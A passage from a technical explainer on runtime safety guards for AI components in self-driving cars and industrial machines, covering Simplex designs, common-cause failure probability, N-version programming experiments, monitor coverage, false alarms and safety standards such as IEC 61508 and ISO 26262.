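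An earlier paper from the same group, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), tested the algorithm on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather recordings by Waymo cars, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. They concluded that it had missed no obstacles. This is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own method, and the same vehicles appear in many successive frames, so the data contain far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

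The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The beams must return.** Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A 100-metre lidar would then see 1 metre ahead. The lowest simulated beam reaches the road only at 3.9 metres, so in dense fog the method guarantees nothing.
- **The obstacle must be wide enough.** The simulated lidar takes a reading every degree. At 21 metres the readings are 37 centimetres apart, and a narrow post can stand between them.
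- **The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.** A pedestrian walking into the road is outside the proof.
- **The data must arrive complete and on time.** Counters, timestamps and a separate processor can help to ensure this.

The guard also does nothing about an obstacle that the AI component has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer, which a car may have to hit to avoid swerving into traffic. The guard can't evaluate that choice, so it leaves the decision to the AI component. The guard might not have helped in the Uber crash, because Uber's system did detect the woman.

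### Letting the guard use some AI output

Perception Simplex can only brake to a stop and has no lane information, so it may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the guard use the AI component's lane positions. The guard brakes for an obstacle the AI component missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

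Safety standards normally forbid a guard from relying on unverified AI output. To find out when an exception is safe, the researchers draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. A fault passes along each arrow with some probability. They call lane detection *independent* of obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other. A function whose output feeds into obstacle detection, such as a program that prepares the images, is *upstream* of it.

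Their formulas use three probabilities:

- f1 is the chance that a lane fault makes the final driving command wrong.
- f2 is the chance that an obstacle fault does so.
- f3 is the chance that a lane fault also disables the guard.

If both detectors are faulty, the chance of a wrong command is:

- without a guard: f1 + f2 − f1f2
- with a guard that ignores lanes: f1
- with a guard that uses lanes: f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3

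The table shows the results when all three probabilities are 0.5.

| Faulty function | No guard | Guard without lane data | Guard with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

These are the chances of a wrong command once the faults have occurred, not accident rates. If only obstacle detection fails, both guards always catch the failure, because the model assumes the lidar method works perfectly within its limits. Lane data weakens the guard only when lane detection is also faulty.

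Upstream outputs are more dangerous because one fault could defeat both the network and its guard. Suppose the guard used images from the preparation program, and a fault there had already made the network miss a pedestrian. If that fault has a 0.5 chance of disabling the guard, and the missed pedestrian has a 0.5 chance of leading to a wrong command, the chance of both is 0.25. If the guard didn't use those images, it would be zero. The design therefore prohibits the guard from using upstream outputs. It also prohibits outputs from functions that come after obstacle detection, such as route planning, because feeding them back would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

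### What the graph leaves out

Two functions can be independent in this sense and still share a source. According to Bansal and colleagues, lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data. In their test system, both outputs also come from a single model, TransFuser++, which turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. They state that the two outputs are independent in this model but don't show whether the outputs share internal layers, as those of a single network often do. One model also normally runs as one program, so all its outputs depend on the same framework, drivers and chip, none of which are in the graph.

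Suppose the camera's device driver keeps delivering the same frame, taken just before a bend. The network misses a stopped car ahead and also reports the lanes where they were a second ago. The lidar guard detects the car, but the network's old lane positions put it in the neighbouring lane, so the guard releases the accelerator instead of braking. A guard that didn't use lane data would have braked.

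The proof still holds because it only covers cases in which lane detection works. But a shared cause makes lane detection and obstacle detection more likely to fail at the same time, and the proof does not establish how often that happens. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane positions is in danger anyway, and that Simplex designs have always assumed that other parts, such as the brakes, work. The comparison is weak because engineers can assure brakes, but not neural networks, by conventional means. They also claim that faulty lane detection creates no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex, which is hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.5 to 0.625 in their own paper.

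A stricter rule would add the sensors, computer and runtime to the graph, and forbid the guard from using any output that shares one of them with obstacle detection. The lane positions would then have to come from somewhere else, such as a separate camera and processor. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that programs can detect lanes without machine learning, although such programs may also be hard to verify.

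### The CARLA and nuPlan experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in CARLA, a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They recorded the AI component's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had not detected the obstacle. Each of three versions made ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane.

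| Version | Own lane: runs with a collision | Neighbouring lane: runs completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Guard without lane data | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Guard with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No version hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The guard without lane data stopped for it nine times out of ten, which shows how restrictive a crude guard can be. Lane data removed most of these stops. The geometric proof is stronger evidence of safety than the lack of collisions, because with only ten runs the true collision rate could be as high as about 31 per cent.

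Neither guarded version completed a run with the obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. A further experiment in the nuPlan simulator tested a way to avoid these stops. The guard sent the missed obstacle's position to the route planner, which could then steer around it. If the new plan was still unsafe, the guard would brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74 per cent). In the successful runs, the planner changed lanes before the guard would have braked. The two links never ran together in one system, because TransFuser++ can't accept obstacle positions from outside.

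The experiments assumed that lane detection was correct, so they never tested the case in which the extra link does harm. They also assumed that all sensors worked. TransFuser++ uses lidar too, so if the guard reads the same unit, dirt on it affects both. The simulated lidar delivered only two scans a second, so a car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres between scans.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty

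Some detectors estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong, for instance because the current picture differs from its training data, instead of observing the road separately. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of these *out-of-distribution* pictures, which call for different responses. Snow or a noisy sensor degrades the picture, and a backup sensor may help. If the network has learned no category that includes dogs, it can't classify a dog correctly. An overturned truck belongs to a known category but looks unusual. An attacker can also alter a picture to fool the network.

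An unfamiliar input is not necessarily one the network will get wrong, however. A network may recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat but miss one in an ordinary street scene. At the time of the survey, the best image classifier on the standard ImageNet test labelled about 91 per cent of the pictures correctly. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have flagged few of the errors.

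A detector can recognise every unfamiliar input and still miss most of the network's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that in 10,000 camera frames the network misses someone in 100, that 500 frames are unfamiliar, and that 40 of the misses occur in those. A detector that recognises unfamiliar frames perfectly would catch 40 of the 100 misses and raise 460 false alarms. Much of the research measures how well detectors recognise unfamiliar data, so a high published score may be a poor guide to the share of errors they catch. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing detectors on wrong predictions instead, separately for each kind of threat. The statistical detectors missed the rotor network's frozen inputs, which is another reason for caution.

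A network's own confidence scores can miss failures. The network can be confidently wrong, like the simulated pedestrian detector that labelled people as statues, and an object it never detects has no score at all. An *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks for the same task, gives a better estimate of uncertainty. If five networks give a shape scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, their disagreement is a warning. But all five may share a gap in their training data and miss the same person. Bansal and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm safety guarantee.

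These detectors are still useful for cautious, reversible responses. A car could slow down when its camera picture looks unusual, and its maker could collect such pictures for the next round of training. A false alarm would delay the car by a few seconds. If the detector missed an unusual picture, the car would be no worse off than without a detector, as long as the backup guard does not depend on it.

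### Crude guards and capable guards

Factories face the same choice between simple guards that engineers can assure and more capable ones that they can't. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a robot arm in a hall shared by workers and driverless goods vehicles. Factories conventionally protect workers with cages and light barriers, and robots often work much more slowly than they could. A simple light barrier stops the arm when anything crosses the beam. The researchers want the arm to stop for a person but keep working when a goods vehicle passes, so they use AI to tell the two apart.

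Engineers can calculate how far the light barrier must stand from the arm. The researchers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so a person would walk 0.8 metres if the arm took half a second to stop. They say that nobody can yet derive definite performance requirements for the AI detector in advance. They propose repeated testing and improvement until the evidence is good enough, but the tests could still miss a case such as a worker crouching beside a goods vehicle.

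The factory could use both. The AI detector would slow the arm when it detected someone approaching, and a conventional scanner close to the arm would stop it if anything came too near. If the AI detector missed a worker, the arm would stop abruptly instead of injuring them, provided the distance at which the scanner triggered allowed for the arm's full speed. The arm would still stop for goods vehicles that came close, so the factory would gain only part of the flexibility it wanted.

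On a road, the crude guard's restrictions are much harder to accept. Suppose engineers extended the lidar guard to moving pedestrians by assuming that anyone might step into the road at 1.6 metres a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs almost two seconds to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road, and a pedestrian can walk about 3 metres in that time. The guard would have to brake for everyone standing within 3 metres of the car's path, an area that covers most of the pavement on a busy street. A more capable guard would brake only for people who are likely to step out, but it would need machine learning to recognise them.

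## How much risk reduction can a detector be credited with?

Suppose that a braking network fails to respond to one dangerous situation in 10,000, and that the radar guard watching it also fails in one out of 10,000. The car hits someone only if both fail at once, so it is tempting to multiply the two probabilities:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

That would be a thousand times better than the strictest figure in the SIL 4 range. But the multiplication is correct only if the two fail *independently*, meaning that the guard is no more likely to fail when the network fails. Separate chips, clocks and power supplies remove many physical causes of shared failure, but the same situation on the road can still make both fail.

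### Hard cases are hard for both

Engineers call each situation that requires a protective action a *demand*, and each of the two components a *channel*. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the probability that channels A and B both fail on a random demand:

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA is the difficulty of a particular demand for channel A, expressed as a probability of failure, and θB is its difficulty for channel B. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels, and negative if demands that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B.

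Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, such as a person in dark clothes on a wet night. Each channel fails on one hard demand in 100 and never on an easy one, so each still has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Both channels fail on a hard demand with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, so the probability of a joint failure across all demands is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶. This is 100 times the 10⁻⁸ given by multiplying the two pfds, and the covariance accounts for 99 per cent of it. The table shows the effect of concentrating the difficulty more or less, with each channel's pfd held at 10⁻⁴.

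| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a channel fails on a hard demand | Chance that both fail on a random demand |
|---|---|---|
| All (no variation) | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |

In the last row, the guard adds no risk reduction. Engineers cannot tell which row applies by testing each channel separately, because those results are the same in every row. They would have to test both channels on the same demands and wait for joint failures, which occur about once per million demands in the second row.

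The formula also explains why engineers prefer a different type of sensor for the guard. Darkness makes a demand harder for a camera but not for a radar. If no demand were hard for both channels, joint failures could be even rarer than 10⁻⁸.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions' outputs are put to a vote. The usual calculation of its benefit assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

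Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities work separately to write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, based on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

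Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 tests with shared failures.

Similar teaching does not explain the result, because the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can differ in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers considered only one of the two. The programmers found the same things difficult, even though the specification was clear on both points in Knight and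 Leveson's opinion.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed the same test 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the AI system often did not change which tests a program failed. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed exactly the same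 tests. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and contributed 218 to that average of 387. Voting hardly helped against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

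### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models also appear to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because two accurate models may both give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

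A detector that compares the outputs of two networks can raise an alarm when they make different mistakes, but it misses the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to mark the answers of others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. In other research, groups of human forecasters usually show correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

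*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The random variation between repeated runs of one model was almost uncorrelated, so asking the same model again and averaging its answers cancels it. But different models tended to misjudge the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 on measures that extreme questions do not distort. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than models from different families, so choosing another supplier would not have removed the shared error.

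None of these studies tested pedestrian detectors, and engineers cannot use a correlation between quiz answers as the covariance in the formula for a car. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that testing how correct or varied AI-written programs are does not supply the covariance either. Engineers can measure joint failures directly, which takes a very long time if such failures are rare, or find an argument that does not need the covariance.

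### A detector that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found such an argument for detectors simple enough to have no faults. One example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was faultless, and it had to meet a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ instead. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler.

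Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one, and let q be the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires B to be imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and the demand cannot change that. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are independent, and the probabilities multiply:

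P(both fail) ≤ pfd(A) × q

If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the detector has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This calculation still holds when demands are hard. Hard demands make an imperfect B more likely to fail when A does, but the bound already assumes that it fails every time A does. A real detector with one obscure fault would usually fail less often than that.

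We can think of q as a proportion. If 100 teams of similar skill built the same detector by the same methods, and one of the results had a fault, q would be 10⁻². The figure of 10⁻⁵ is therefore an average over possible detectors. But a carmaker installs the same program in every car, so either every car has a perfect detector or none does. Over a million demands, the average is ten accidents, but the carmaker faces a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of up to 1,000.

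Littlewood and Rushby considered values of q, the probability that the software is imperfect, between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, though they acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Evidence for such a value would include mathematical proofs that the program meets its specification, and tests without failures. A guard that contains a trained network can hardly be considered perfect, because it will surely misjudge some picture.

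Perfection also applies only to the program, not to the rule it enforces. A program can check perfectly whether a lidar beam has returned and still miss a pedestrian whose coat absorbs the beam. How well the rule matches the danger varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability. The bound therefore does not justify any credit for failures that the rule cannot detect.

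### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The proof treats pfd(A) and q as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. If the same doubt applies to both, multiplying their averages gives too low a result.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood the hazard, in which case pfd(A) is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻³. If they misunderstood it, pfd(A) is 10⁻² and q is 10⁻¹. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then take the average:

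0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

This is about eight times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the developers were wrong about the hazard.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest collecting all such shared doubts in one number, C, and assuming that both channels are useless if any of them is justified:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd(A) × q

They propose 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failures. With a pfd of 10⁻³ and a q of 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels then brings little benefit. If engineers reduce both pfd and q to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the system still gets credit for only about 10⁻⁵.

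Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pfd(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This works however the two beliefs are related, but it doesn't limit how bad the system might be in the other 15 per cent of cases.

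### Quasi-perfect detectors

Long testing cannot distinguish a perfect detector from one that fails once in a billion demands. As a result, even an endless run of successful tests may not increase a cautious assessor's confidence in perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore relaxed the requirement. They call a detector *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is no higher than some tiny number ε. If q is now the probability that it is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

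P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + pfd(A) × q

The first term covers a quasi-perfect detector, which may still fail with probability up to ε. The second covers any other detector, which we again assume fails whenever A does. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and the earlier values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the bound rises only from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

The right ε depends on how many times the detector has to work. A reactor might make two demands a year for 50 years, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99 per cent chance that the detector never fails in that time. A million cars that each need emergency braking ten times make ten million demands, and the same 99 per cent chance requires an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

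Tests now count as evidence, but engineers need a great many of them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented examples, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the initial upper limit on q is 78 per cent. After 100,000 tests without failure, the limit has fallen only to 74 per cent, because a detector slightly worse than ε would probably have passed them all too. After 10 million, the limit is 0.014 per cent.

Their examples also show how much a small doubt can raise the guaranteed upper limit on the average system pfd. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pfd(A) is below 10⁻⁵, and 95 per cent confident that q is below 10⁻², with ε = 10⁻⁷. The limit is then about 0.05, because the remaining 5 per cent of probability might fall on a system that always fails. If the assessor can also rule out a pfd(A) above 10⁻³ and a q above 10⁻¹, the limit drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Evidence that rules out a very unreliable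 channel can therefore be more useful than evidence that a good channel is slightly better.

### When better training weakens the monitor

Many safety arguments use a simpler calculation for a guard that runs alongside an AI component:

accident rate = rate of dangerous failures × (1 − coverage)

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used a driving simulator to show that improving a car's neural network does not always make the car safer by the same factor. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a detector's coverage, measured once, will still hold after they retrain the network.

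A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program, the monitor, used lidar to brake before a collision. The team saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version with the same monitor in 2,400 scenarios that varied in route and amount of traffic. The table compares the second and fifth versions when the number of other vehicles was doubled.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
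|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove better on its own, but the car with the monitor crashed 18 per cent more often. Its crash rate, averaged over all traffic conditions, was 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who relied on the coverage measured with the second version would have predicted 0.107.

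Coverage depends on which mistakes the network makes. Suppose an early version often runs into the back of slow vehicles, a mistake the lidar brake handles well. Training removes most of these mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining ones are hard for the monitor, such as collisions with cars that appear from the side. Coverage falls, but the car becomes less safe only if the new version also makes more of the mistakes that the monitor cannot handle, perhaps because it drives faster through junctions. In the simulation, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.17 to 0.20, so mistakes of this kind must have become more frequent.

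All the versions came from a single course of training, and each crashed at least once every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. But it undermines one argument for hardening a network, which is that 100 times fewer dangerous failures will mean 100 times fewer accidents in the guarded car. A carmaker can make that claim only after testing the new network together with the guard, and must repeat the test after each retraining.

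### The price of false alarms

A guard that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each has a one in a million chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the car stops for no reason about once every 28 hours:

1,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 27.8 hours

In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, this comes to 36,000 false stops a day. Reducing that to one false stop in 10,000 hours of driving would require the guard to raise no more than about three false alarms per billion checks.

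False alarms are rarely independent, though, because successive checks examine almost the same scene. If a metal plate in the road triggers 20 alarms in a row, the car stops once instead of 20 times. At the same average rate of one false alarm per million checks, false stops would then be about 560 hours apart. Dependence also makes it less effective to wait for three alarms in a row before stopping. That rule would nearly eliminate false stops if alarms were independent, but it makes them only about ten times rarer if one false alarm in ten comes from something that stays in view for three checks.

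Terrosi and colleagues' monitor, which also ran ten checks a second, raised false alarms on 0.4 to 1 per cent of them. That is an average of one every 10 to 25 seconds, although some probably came in clusters. The team counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false, so a few may have been early warnings.

Engineers can judge whether a guard is worthwhile by comparing its false stops with the accidents it prevents. A more reliable network needs a guard with fewer false alarms, because there are fewer failures to catch. Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the guard catches 90 per cent of these failures but makes a false stop every 28 hours. The guard then makes about 40 false stops for each failure it catches, which most people would accept to avoid hitting a pedestrian. If the network fails only once in a million hours, the same guard makes about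 40,000 false stops for each failure it catches, and some of those stops may themselves cause collisions.

Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents that show the harm a false alarm can do. In one, in 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The program worked as specified, but the rule was wrong for that situation.

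In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had failed to pass on its commands to the fuel pumps. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones. The pilots could have investigated such a warning calmly, so an occasional false alarm would have done little harm.

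### How engineers estimate coverage

Waiting for real failures on the road is slow and puts people at risk, so engineers usually estimate coverage from simulated failures or injected faults.

Terrosi and colleagues recorded the network's commands during trips without the monitor, then replayed them with the monitor on so that it faced the same crashes. If they had simply repeated a trip with the monitor on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car, and the crash might never have occurred. During the replay, the monitor could raise alerts throughout but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This method measures how well the monitor prevents crashes, but it doesn't count any crashes that unnecessary braking would cause.

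The number of failures used to test a detector limits the coverage engineers can claim for it. If the detector catches all of n randomly chosen failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of all such failures. To claim 99.9 per cent coverage at that confidence, they therefore need about 3,000 failures without a miss.

A detector's coverage, the share of dangerous failures it catches, is difficult to measure because the injected failures have to occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose a detector catches every frozen camera image but only 20 per cent of overlooked pedestrians. Frozen images are easy to produce, so engineers make them 90 per cent of the test and measure a coverage of 92 per cent. If 90 per cent of the dangerous failures on the road are overlooked pedestrians, the true coverage is 28 per cent. The engineers would conclude that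 the detector makes accidents 12.5 times rarer, when it makes them only about 1.4 times rarer.

Injected faults may also be easier to detect than the faults left in a finished product, because testing has already removed the obvious ones. A fault that affects one demand in ten has almost no chance of surviving 200 tests, while one that affects one demand in 10,000 survives them 98 per cent of the time. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the cosine mistake caused only 71 to 206 failures per million tests in the programs that contained it. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. One explanation they suggest is that testing catches individual slips but leaves the misunderstandings that many programmers share. A tool that flips random bits or changes random lines of code will rarely produce the kind of fault that a misunderstanding causes. Checksums also did worse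 on faulty machines than in tests with injected errors.

Engineers can base the injected faults on records of real failures and report coverage separately for each type of fault. If they do not know how often each type occurs on the road, the cautious choice is to claim only the lowest coverage, which is 20 per cent for the detector in the example.

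## What do standards and regulators accept?

A carmaker that has measured its guard's coverage still has to convince an assessor that the guard makes an unproven network acceptable. The assessor works from published documents, most of which are voluntary. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as recommendations. IEC leaves product certification to independent companies. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a law or a contract requires it.

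Even without such a law, ignoring the standards is risky. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), written by a working group at the British engineering institution, says UK authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety where necessary. For established technology, companies normally do this by following standards, or they can argue from first principles where none exist. The working group found that AI development methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers need alternative arguments. It also warned that following its own guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

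IEC 61508 covers industry in general, ISO 26262 covers cars and IEC 62304 covers medical software. Aircraft makers have the run-time assurance standard ASTM F3269, a process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, and guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 deal with AI or autonomous machines, as does the EU AI Act, which is a law.

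| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industry | 2010 edition current, third edition close to publication |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Published in January 2024, successor TS 22440 in preparation |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in cars | Published in December 2024, full standard at an early stage |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft with run-time monitors | Revised in 2021 |
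| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft | Still a draft in 2025 |
| EASA rules on AI | Aviation | Proposal published for comment in November 2025 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Published in 2006, amended in 2015 |
| UL 4600 | Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| EU AI Act | AI sold or used in the EU | Law since August 2024, high-risk duties postponed |

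### AI in the industrial standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and has no rules for trained models. The third edition brings AI into its scope. IEC closed the vote on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The 2025 draft uses three classes of AI technology from ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469. In Class I, developers can meet the existing safety standards. In Class II, they can't fully meet them, but known additional methods can compensate. In Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. The draft applies to Class I, and to Class II with the extra requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although engineers can still assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that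 runs it. The rotor-angle network might qualify for Class II because engineers can measure the right answer. A pedestrian detector is harder to classify, and its class could determine whether it may perform a safety function at all.

The AI component may not need to perform a safety function. TR 5469 grades AI by how it is used. The most demanding grade covers AI that makes decisions within a safety function. A lower grade covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. If a conventional guard performs the whole safety function, the AI component belongs in this lower grade.

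TR 5469 describes several protective designs, including switching away from the AI component when a detector finds a problem and using a supervision function to keep the system within safe limits. As a technical report, it provides information but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part of TS 22440, includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the committee draft of the third part, gives examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026.

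IEC 61508 already has a rule that suits a guarded AI component. In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system runs the process and a separate safety system shuts it down. Engineers do not have to build the control system to a SIL, but they must meet four conditions:

- They must support its claimed rate of dangerous failures with evidence, such as operating experience.
- They may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however good the evidence.
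- They must identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- They must keep it independent of the safety system.

Suppose the tolerable accident rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the AI component is credited with the lowest permitted failure rate. The guard then needs a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the AI component instead fails dangerously every 1,000 hours, the guard has to act about nine times a year. Above one demand a year, IEC 61508 grades the guard by its dangerous failures per hour, and this guard would have to achieve 10⁻⁸. An unreliable AI component therefore makes the guard harder to certify, even though the AI component itself needs no SIL.

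### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 allows *ASIL decomposition*, in which engineers divide one safety requirement between two elements and build each to a lower integrity level than the original. The reasoning is that if two independent elements can each meet the requirement, it takes a fault in both to cause harm.

Suppose a self-driving car has the requirement "brake in time for any solid obstacle in the car's path", and the risk analysis rates it ASIL D. The camera network and the radar guard can each command the brakes. The engineers may choose any of these allocations:

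| Option | Camera network and host software | Radar guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | QM(D) | ASIL D(D) |
| 2 | ASIL A(D) | ASIL C(D) |
| 3 | ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) |

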